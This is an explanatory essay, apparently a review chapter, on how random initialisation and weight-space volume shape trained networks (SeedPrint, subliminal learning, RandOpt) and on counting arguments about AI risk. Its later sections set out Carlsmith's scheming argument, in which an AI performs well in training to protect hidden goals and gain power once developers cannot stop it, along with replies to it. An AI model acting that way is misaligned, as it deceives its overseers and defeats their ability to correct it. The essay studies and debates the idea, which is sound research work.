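Guess-and-check quickly becomes infeasible as the training set grows. With two classes and 32 examples, guessing each label independently would get them all right about once in 4 billion tries. With ten classes and 600 examples, it would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Simplicity bias can greatly improve these odds, but not enough to make guess-and-check feasible for large training sets.

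*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates what drawing weights at random would find, without running the search. All weights in its networks are +1 or −1, so the base model, with 75,958 weights, has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. The paper estimates how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

They used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. A program moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate g for each pair of accuracies. If a flip would lead to a pair with estimate g′, the program accepts it with probability

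min(1, g/g′).

Suppose one pair has an estimate of 1,000 and another has an estimate of 10. The program always accepts a move from the first to the second, but accepts the reverse move only 1% of the time. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for its current pair by a factor greater than 1, which makes another visit less likely. Once it has visited all pairs about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues. In the end, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers of settings.

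Nearly all the weight settings that classify every training image correctly, measured by volume, have test accuracies within a narrow range. The table shows test accuracy for the base model, and its score for random solutions is the peak of this range.

| Dataset | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
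| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap between random solutions and gradient descent on MNIST falls from 30.2 points with 30 training images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient methods generally shrinks as the training set grows. Their deeper and wider models also had smaller gaps with 600 images than with 30, though going from 300 to 600 did not shrink the gap in every model.

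But the gap in accuracy inevitably shrinks somewhat as all the scores approach 100%. Measured by errors, random solutions did 1.7 times as badly as gradient descent on MNIST with 30 images, and 2.2 times as badly with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, and compared with SGD on MNIST, it fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Random solutions made more errors in every case, but the evidence that the gap shrinks is mixed.

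Pakman and colleagues see their result as connecting Peleg and Hein's work on tiny training sets with a study of larger ones. That study, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), found that typical low-loss networks generally did better than those found by SGD, especially when the networks were narrow. The amount of data may well explain part of the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in their networks and methods. Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example from the study, the advantage vanished in wide enough networks. Nobody has yet tested the same architecture on training sets ranging from a few dozen examples to a large dataset.

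They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so its volume alone can't explain its success. Simplicity bias is a property of the network, and if the data follow a simple rule, the bias gives a large volume to solutions that follow the rule. On this account, which seems right, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias when the data are simple enough.

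### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability that random initialisation would produce a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. Their answer is about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or one in a number with 360 million zeros.

They start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the model's predictions differ too much from the original ones. The limit is an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.01 nats. If r is the distance to this limit and n the number of weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of

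rⁿ

over all directions. For a language model, they also weight each point by the probability that the initial distribution gives it.

The average is hard to estimate because a few long directions dominate it. With only 1,000 weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 21,000 times as much. A sample of random directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by using the optimiser's record of past gradients to choose flatter directions more often. This raised their estimates, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the truth.

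The figure for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, while computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Either the estimate is still much too low, or many trained weights lie far outside the usual range of the starting distribution.

The estimate covers only the region around one solution, and only the points in that region that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving it. Other weight settings give exactly the same behaviour. For example, one can reorder 1,000 hidden units in a layer in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing what the network computes. Other language models make different predictions and are just as good. The chance of drawing *any* good language model must therefore be higher than the chance of drawing this one, but the estimate doesn't show how much higher.

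The volume hypothesis is about how common good solutions are relative to bad ones, so such a tiny probability doesn't count against it either. A good solution could have a probability of one in 10^1,000,000 and still be far more common than a bad one that fits the training data equally well.

Scherlis and Belrose tested this comparison on an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and had a smaller neighbourhood at the end of training. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but they deliberately trained the poisoned network towards bad solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how often SGD would find such solutions by itself.

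The neighbourhoods of both networks tended to shrink during training, as did Pythia's. A smaller neighbourhood takes more bits to specify, so its size also measures how complex the network's behaviour has become. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements could one day help detect hidden behaviour in a model.

### Random changes to a trained model

Random search works much better when it starts from a large trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small random number to every weight of pretrained language models and checked whether the changed models did better on particular tasks. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change improves the score by at least a given margin m:

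δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score, θ the trained weights and ε the random change. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose with size. On some tasks, most random changes helped.

Few changes helped with every task, and one might improve mathematics but make chemistry worse, while another did the reverse. Gan and Isola used this variety in a method called RandOpt. It tries several thousand random changes, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and has the 50 resulting models vote on each new question. With 5,000 changes, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems from 79.8% to 87.1%.

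Part of RandOpt's gain is superficial because it comes from fixing the format of answers. In a breakdown that counted badly formatted answers as wrong, RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. With the same training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard methods such as reinforcement learning, but RandOpt voted across several models, while some of those baselines gave only one answer per question. The standard methods also improve with voting, and RandOpt is substantially weaker when it keeps only one model.

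The same method failed on untrained networks, where accuracy stayed near zero at every size tested. It didn't help a trained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters either. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves. Before training, small random changes to the weights hardly affected the predictions. After training on several types of curve, such changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted the test curve well.

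The random changes contain no information about the tasks, and choosing 50 out of 5,000 candidates adds at most about 400 bits, which is tiny for a model with 3 billion parameters. Nearly all of what the selected models can do must therefore come from pretraining.

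## What the starting weights leave in a trained network

Every training run starts from weights drawn at random, at a scale that an engineer has chosen. The scale is a single number, and the seed determines the millions of numbers in the draw. Researchers test whether the scale still matters after training by varying it and averaging over many seeds, and whether the draw matters by changing the seed at a fixed scale.

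### When the scale still matters

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network with residual connections on CIFAR-10. They tried 25 scales for the starting weights, the largest 25 times the smallest, with ten seeds for each. They define initialisation memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

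With plain SGD, a learning rate (step size) of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, the networks got more than 99.5% of the training images right at every scale. On test images, average accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest, a gap of about 26.5 points. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this. Other ways of training reduced the gap:

| Training method | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
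|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Standard tuned recipe | – | 0.0 |

Adam is an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The weight penalty adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, so every step also shrinks them slightly. The standard recipe combines a learning rate of 0.1 with a weaker penalty, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) and randomly altered copies of the training images. It gave the highest test accuracy, 94.2%.

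Das and colleagues explain the effect of the penalty with a network that has only two weights and computes abx. Its loss is (abx − y)². If the steps are very small, a changes at a rate of −2x(abx − y)b, and b at a rate of −2x(abx − y)a. It follows that a² and b² always change at the same rate, so the difference

D = a² − b²

stays constant throughout training. Take x = y = 1. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, training ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Starting from a = 0.2 and b = 0, it ends at about 1.01 and 0.99. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, so the gradient is zero and further training changes nothing.

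A penalty that shrinks each weight at rate λ makes D shrink as e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of all the step sizes, so the decay depends on λt rather than on the number of passes. In the image network, the gap was 17.4 points when λt was about 0.94 and less than one point when it was about 4.7. The randomness of SGD also shrinks D, but only in proportion to the squared step size divided by the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.001 this has very little effect, even over 5,000 passes. Adam scales the steps of a and b separately, so the changes in a² and b² no longer match, and D changes much faster.

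The two-weight model explains why the trained weights still depend on their starting scale, but not why accuracy is lower, since both solutions compute the same function. A likely reason is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside this network. If the weights before a normalisation layer are 25 times larger, the layer's output stays the same, but the gradient is 25 times smaller. Each SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. The network stays close to its random features, much as in lazy training, until a penalty shrinks the weights enough for them to change direction.

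Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random start, but their experiment doesn't show this. Teney and colleagues found that scale hardly affects how simple the functions of random ReLU networks are, so all 25 scales probably started with much the same simplicity bias, and comparing them can't show whether training erased it.

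The result may not carry over to language models either. In Stern and colleagues' experiment, starting only the embeddings at a smaller scale made the trained model better.

### Recognising a model by its seed

The token that an untrained GPT-2 favours most depends on the random seed. Li and colleagues use such biases to test whether two models started from the same weights, a method they call SeedPrint. An overlapping team described an earlier version in *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

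The method gives both models the same random inputs and records the final hidden state, a list of 768 numbers in a small model. It averages each position in the list over all inputs and keeps the positions whose averages are among the highest in both models. (Tong and colleagues use the lowest averages, because they expect training to disturb these less.) For each position kept, the method then checks whether the inputs that give a high value in one model also tend to give a high value in the other.

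SeedPrint measures this with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of input pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Suppose four inputs give 3, 1, 4 and 2 in one model and 5, 2, 4 and 1 in the other. The models agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so the correlation is 0.33. SeedPrint compares the correlations from all shared positions with those from two tables of independent random numbers. If the models' correlations are higher, with a p-value below 0.01, it classifies the models as related.

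The surviving signal is extremely weak. Tong and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.006 between a trained model and its untrained version, so the two agree on 50.3% of pairs instead of 50%. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.0067 at a single position. Averaging over 50 independent positions reduces this noise to about 0.0009, which makes the signal clear.

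Li and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style and Qwen-style models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. SeedPrint matched every trained model to its own starting weights and none to the starting weights of another seed, although the models were trained on the same text in the same order. The lowest p-value in the comparisons between different seeds was 0.026. SeedPrint also identified models after further training on children's stories or program code.

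Li and colleagues also tested larger models, comparing Llama-2-7B with models that other developers had built from it. SeedPrint linked all of them to Llama-2-7B, including CodeLlama, which had trained on another 500 billion tokens (p = 0.002). But these models started from the finished Llama-2, so they may also share anything it had learned. Direct evidence that a trace of the random starting weights survives extends only to about 10 billion tokens of training, far below the trillions that developers use for current models.

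The published error rates have the same limitation, because Tong and colleagues also looked for models derived from finished ones. They tested 58 models from six families. At the 0.01 threshold, the rates of missed relatives and false alarms added up to 0.8% overall and 7.7% in the worst case. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.5% and 99.4% for two methods that compare the weights directly. Four seeds are too few to estimate an error rate for telling seeds apart.

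SeedPrint works on LLaMA-style models even though these hardly favour any one token before training. It only needs the two models being compared to respond to random inputs in a slightly similar way. Trained weights are the starting weights plus all the changes made in training, so a faint similarity isn't surprising.

Such a faint trace is little evidence of how a model behaves on ordinary text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models trained on identical data apart by the ordinary text they wrote, even when only the random seed differed. However, a seed can affect the result by changing the course of training, even if the trained model doesn't resemble its untrained version.

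### Subliminal learning

One network can learn from another in ways that mostly fail unless the two share their starting weights. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything else and train a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

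Here the shared starting weights are those of a trained language model, so teacher and student also share all their earlier training. A smaller experiment with handwritten digits isolates the effect of random starting weights. Teacher and student start as the same untrained network, with ten outputs for the digits and a few meaningless extra outputs. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the ten outputs. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and never sees a digit or a label. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three extra outputs are enough for the student to get over 50% of test digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, report that the student learns to recognise digits this way only if it has the same starting weights as the teacher.

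Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let g list the slopes of one extra output with respect to every weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·Δ. A gradient step of size ε that reduces half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

ε (g·Δ) g.

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ:

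ε (g·Δ)².

A square is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's change on any input. For example, if Δ = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), then g·Δ = 3 − 2 = 1, and the student moves along (3, −1). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the inner product of its step with Δ is still positive. If Δ came from a gradient step that lowered the loss on digits, a small step by the student will lower that loss too, or at least not raise it.

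The argument fails if the student starts from different random weights. The difference between the outputs then comes mostly from the difference between two unrelated sets of starting weights, which contains no information about digits.

The theorem covers only a single small step, while training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment throughout training in the digit experiment. It was weak but consistently positive, and contributed to what the student learned. Li, Ying and colleagues also show that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass from teacher to student, because each input can move the student in at most as many directions as there are extra outputs.

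### Transfer without shared starting weights

In language models, the role of the starting weights is less clear. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the training method and the prompt. They trained their student models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

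*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found subliminal learning when training all the weights of a small Pythia model with plain SGD, so the effect isn't only a product of LoRA. They also tested pairs of models that shared only part of their history. A run counted as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The controls had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The gains are medians over the successful runs, in percentage points.

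| What teacher and student share | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: gain | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo. Sharing the starting weights clearly helps in Pythia but makes no clear difference in OLMo, where sharing the text seems to help slightly more. Transfer between different models is much weaker than within one model, but Tang and colleagues' tests show that it occurs.

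This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that shared starting weights are enough under certain conditions, not that they are necessary. But it is evidence against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share them because two models with different starting weights won't connect a preference to the same changes in the numbers.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests how a preference might pass anyway. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Of the transfer within a model, 40% to 92% survived in Pythia and 5% to 36% survived in OLMo. Two models that learned from similar text may associate some of the same numbers with the same animals, so a signal this simple could pass between them.

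### Abilities that some seeds never acquire

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers after reading it once in full and then its start again. Some of the smaller models never learned this, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size succeeded. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the time still varied from seed to seed.

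The ability appeared suddenly, when several attention heads switched from nearly uniform attention to specific patterns, which for this task are those of an induction head. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had lacked the ability because it had not yet learned these patterns.

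Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the seed. Baherwani and colleagues' test is stricter than it needs to be, because they count a model as successful only if the right token ranks first, usually on a single example. But the probability of the right token also jumped within a short period, so the sharp change isn't just an effect of the scoring.

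Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to the starting weights, but this is uncertain because a new seed in the Pythia series can also change the order of the training data, as Tang and colleagues point out for the models with 160 million parameters. Separating the two effects would require models that share either the starting weights or the data order and differ in the other, like those in Tang and colleagues' experiment. The seed may also affect only *when* a model learns something. A small model that fails at the end of training might have succeeded with more training, since larger models succeed with every seed.

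### Where different seeds converge

Networks trained from different starting weights can make very similar predictions. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 language models 250 short prompts and recorded the 20 tokens each model favoured just before its last layers. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 13 tokens, the overlap is 13/27, or 0.48.

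That was the average for Pythia models of different sizes, which had trained on the same data but shared no weights. Models with no known connection averaged 0.22, or about seven shared tokens. Three models that had gone through heavy further training overlapped with the models they came from at 0.39, less than the Pythia models did with each other. The overlap can be much higher when the further training is lighter. The highest, 0.81, was between Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-following version.

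RWKV, a recurrent network trained on the same text as Pythia, was as similar to the Pythia models as they were to each other, so the change in architecture made little difference. Two Pythia models already had clearly similar lists after 0.7% of training, when the right answer to a factual question was among their top 20 tokens only 2% of the time. Correct answers alone therefore don't explain the similarity.

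These lists come from near the end of the network, where training pushes all models towards the same text, so they are weaker evidence that the earlier layers converge. Song and colleagues' map of trained models suggests some convergence in the earlier layers too, but two networks can match on such summary measures and still represent individual words or facts differently.

Some features of trained models may come from the architecture, regardless of the random seed. Trained language models often direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token means nothing. Researchers call this an attention sink, and Li and colleagues trace it to the untrained network. Attention there is nearly a plain average over the tokens so far, so its output at position i has only 1/i of the variance at the first position, which makes the first position stand out. When they multiplied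 attention's output at position i by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length, the sinks almost disappeared from the trained model. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21.02, compared with 21.33 without the change. But they kept the multiplication throughout training, so the experiment changed the architecture as well as the starting state, and can't show which change mattered.

SeedPrint and *TokenPrint* can both be right because they compare different things. The order of the hidden units in a layer doesn't matter, so the data doesn't determine which unit does which job. The seed does, and SeedPrint compares the same numbered positions in two models. *TokenPrint* compares the words they predict, which depend mainly on the training text. On this evidence, the seed determines how a network arranges what it learns and leaves a faint trace on random inputs. It may also affect when a small model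 acquires an ability, and whether it does so before training ends. Most of what a well-trained network predicts depends on its data, while the architecture mainly affects how easily the network learns and which patterns appear with every seed. The scale of the starting weights matters when training changes them too little to erase its effect.

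## The argument from minds drawn at random

Some writers on AI risk treat a future AI system as a draw from a vast range of possible minds. They reason that because few of these minds would share human values, the system will probably have bad goals. This is a counting argument, an inference from "most possible systems of this kind have property X" to "training will probably produce a system with property X".

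### Mind design space

The idea of a space of minds is older than its use in AI safety. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". In AI safety, the idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about "mind design space" in 2008. He drew all humans as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, because members of one species share the same brain design. AI systems need not share anything, and Yudkowsky wrote that two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

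Yudkowsky also argued that, because there are about 2 to the power of a trillion descriptions of a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about every mind that fits in a trillion bits has an enormous number of chances to be false, while a claim that at least one such mind has some property has as many chances to be true. He advised against saying what all minds or no minds will do.

That is good advice, and it rules out inferring that an AI will be kind merely because it is intelligent. But it concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them. The wiki entry on the subject at the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, goes further. It attributes standard human emotions and senses to pressures in our ancestral environment, and says we can't expect them in "a random alien or AI". This is reasonable for an AI with no connection to people. It is less clear for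 a model trained on human writing, since such a model is not chosen at random from all possible minds.

### Three things to draw at random

Arguments about random minds can refer to three different draws: random weights, random weights that fit the training data, or a random goal for a system that is already capable. These draws can give very different answers. Suppose a network has a million possible weight settings, of which 999,000 produce gibberish and 1,000 do well in training. Among the settings that do well, 900 produce networks that pursue the intended goal, and the other 100 are split evenly among 50 hidden goals.

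| What is random | Chance of a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| The weights | 0.01% |
| The weights, among settings that do well in training | 10% |
| The goal, among goals that go with doing well in training | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a long list of bad goals can go together with a small share of bad networks.

Initialising a neural network means drawing its weights at random. In practice, the resulting network strings together unrelated tokens and is not an agent. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that such a draw will practically never match even a small trained model. Because the network has no goals, good or bad, its behaviour is not direct evidence about the goals of trained systems.

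The disputed claims about AI risk concern weights drawn at random from those that fit the data, and goals drawn at random. Guess-and-check draws such weights by sampling at random until a sample fits, but it is feasible only for very small tasks, so nobody can use it to find a system capable enough to have plans. No known procedure draws a goal at random and puts it into a capable system, so a distribution over goals can only describe someone's uncertainty.

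### Carlsmith's argument about hidden goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets out a counting argument about AI systems that hide their goals. He calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such an AI might behave well so that its developers don't change its goals, then pursue those goals once the developers can no longer stop it.

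Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards its actions. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It could want gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, and collect coins for now as part of its plan. Carlsmith's argument has four steps:

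1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. In this sense, more of the possible high-reward systems are schemers.
4. Other things equal, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming is a good strategy. This is true only if good behaviour protects the AI's goal from further training and the AI has a realistic chance of gaining enough power later to make waiting worthwhile. Carlsmith isn't sure that either condition holds. If either fails, wanting staples gives an AI no reason to collect coins, and most of the supposed schemers should not be counted.

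He also discusses a common way counting arguments go wrong. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people can still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. His argument partly allows for this, since it counts only systems that get high reward. The remaining question is whether training also favours some high-reward systems over others.

The fourth step follows directly only if SGD is about equally likely to select each individual system, which Carlsmith doubts. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, treating all restaurants as equally likely gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes might treat the two cuisines as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance for each.

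Training might produce a non-schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber the rest. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like one, a ratio of about 10³⁰ to 1. A large training run may have more than a million steps of gradient descent. If each step halves that ratio, 100 steps make the two kinds equally likely, and ten more make non-schemers about 1,000 times as likely.

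However, a training step changes the ratio only if it favours one kind over the other. If schemers and non-schemers give the same answers and get the same reward, a million steps may leave the ratio unchanged. Carlsmith suggests that schemers could get less reward because they have to do extra reasoning, for example about whether they have an opportunity to escape. Whether the ratio changes therefore depends largely on whether this difference in reward is large enough for SGD to respond to it.

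Because of these doubts, Carlsmith relies on a weaker version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think that training avoids them. He calls this version unprincipled and informal, and worries that he may find it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for AI that is somewhat better than human-level, has goals, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. This estimate is a personal judgement and isn't calculated from a count.

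### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that SGD will nearly always produce networks that overfit. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that has only memorised its training data can do almost anything on new data, while one that does well on new data has to compute a fairly specific function. Yet trained networks usually generalise reasonably well.

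They calculate the numbers for adding two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible questions (counting numbers with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from questions to answers is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all 992 training questions. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these with more than 50% accuracy on other questions was too small for their software to compute, but logarithms give an estimate. For N remaining questions, there are about 2^N ways to choose which half to get right, and a random function gets a given half right with probability 19,999^(−N/2). The share is therefore around 1 in 10^185,000,000, yet networks trained on these 992 questions did generalise.

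Belrose and Pope reject the idea that the bad functions should be left out of the count because networks can't represent them. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. On a two-class task, these networks scored below 53% on new data, while networks trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. This shows that networks can represent some bad functions, but a small network can't represent most of the functions in the addition example. Specifying one of them takes about 179 megabytes, and a network with ten million 32-bit weights holds only 40 megabytes.

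Belrose and Pope think both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely. Applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it would imply that dice often balance on a corner. It would also give any event a probability of 50% if the possibilities were divided into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

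The parallel refutes the inference from a large number of bad functions to a high probability of getting one, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. An overfitted network does poorly on test data, while a schemer would do well on ordinary test data. So even if SGD tends to produce networks that pass such tests, we can't infer which of two systems it is more likely to produce when both pass.

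Carlsmith accepts that the strict version of his argument is weak, but he defended the hazy version in a reply to the essay. He argued that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before seeing any evidence. Learning that SGD avoids overfitting reveals one of SGD's biases. Similarly, learning that Bob plays golf in a city full of cinemas reveals one of his preferences, but not much about where he eats. To extend the evidence to scheming, someone would have to name a property whose absence leads SGD to avoid overfitting, and show that schemers lack it too.

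### Whether goals are the right thing to count

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal that could have been drawn separately from the rest of it. Some discussions of scheming assume that an AI has a "goal slot", and that if someone changed its contents, the AI would keep working but pursue the new goal. Belrose and Pope consider this design unlikely, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to learn a great deal that is useless for its actual task. They think a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people say it has a goal when that is a useful summary of those habits.

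If they are right, a list of possible goals, like a list of possible functions, is a poor basis for probabilities. But an AI can plan without a clean goal slot. Carlsmith's reply gives the example of buying a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there. He has a representation of that aim, and it explains what he does, even though human brains are messy. Future AI systems could plan in a similar way, so this objection makes the random draw of goals less plausible but doesn't rule out hidden goals.

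### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the overfitting parallel relies on counting functions, which wrongly predicts overfitting. Training selects weights, and many different weight settings can compute the same function. He therefore holds that a sound argument has to count weight settings, or the algorithms they carry out.

For example, suppose the training data lie on a straight line. Infinitely many functions pass through the points, and only one of them is a line. But a huge number of programs compute that line, including ones with extra code that never affects the answer.

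A rough calculation treats a network as a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers takes up half of the program, the other 4 million bits can contain anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 programs. If a simple rule that produces the same training answers takes up one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, which gives 2^7,992,000 programs. The programs with the rule outnumber those with the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000, even though the ones with the table can do many more different things on new data. Random networks show a similar simplicity bias, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise when the data follow a simple rule.

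Some defenders of the counting argument think that the corrected count still favours schemers. A non-schemer's program has to specify the intended goal, while a schemer's can leave its goal to whatever happens to be in the unused bits. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes h bits, and that the machinery for scheming takes s bits which a non-schemer doesn't need. If everything else is equal, the ratio of schemers to non-schemers is

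2^(h − s).

If h is 50 and s is 20, schemers are about a billion times as common. If s is 80, non-schemers are.

Nobody knows either number. Carlsmith points out that any capable AI will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, whatever its goal. The goal then only has to refer to one of these concepts, and picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning is larger than the advantage of its simpler goal. Part of that disadvantage is the time the reasoning takes, which counting programs leaves out.

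Hubinger's correction fixes the form of the argument, but the conclusion still depends on the result of the count. He said that researchers don't understand the weights of real networks well enough to do this count effectively. Even an exact count would describe only random weights that fit the data, and Peleg and Hein's experiments suggest that SGD can favour a small, untypical subset of those weights.

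### Random from our point of view

Other defenders say that "random" in their argument always referred to our ignorance of which training methods lead to which goals, not to random weights or chance events in training. They say the problem would remain even if training were completely deterministic. In the same way, someone who hasn't looked at a coin under a cup can reasonably give heads a probability of 50%, even though the coin has already landed.

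This reply doesn't depend on how untrained networks behave or on the claim that SGD selects at random. But it works only to the extent that people don't know how training will generalise. A later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that language models trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. Developers can therefore predict something about how training will generalise.

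The same commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. This goal was wrong but closely connected to its training, and moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected it. However, the agent was far too simple to scheme. An AI that understood its training might collect the coin in the new episodes whatever its goal was, in which case the extra examples would reveal nothing about that goal.

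The argument also requires turning ignorance about a superintelligent AI's goals into a probability. A coin has two obvious outcomes and a familiar way of producing them, but there is no agreed list of possible goals to spread the probability over.

### Bertrand's paradox

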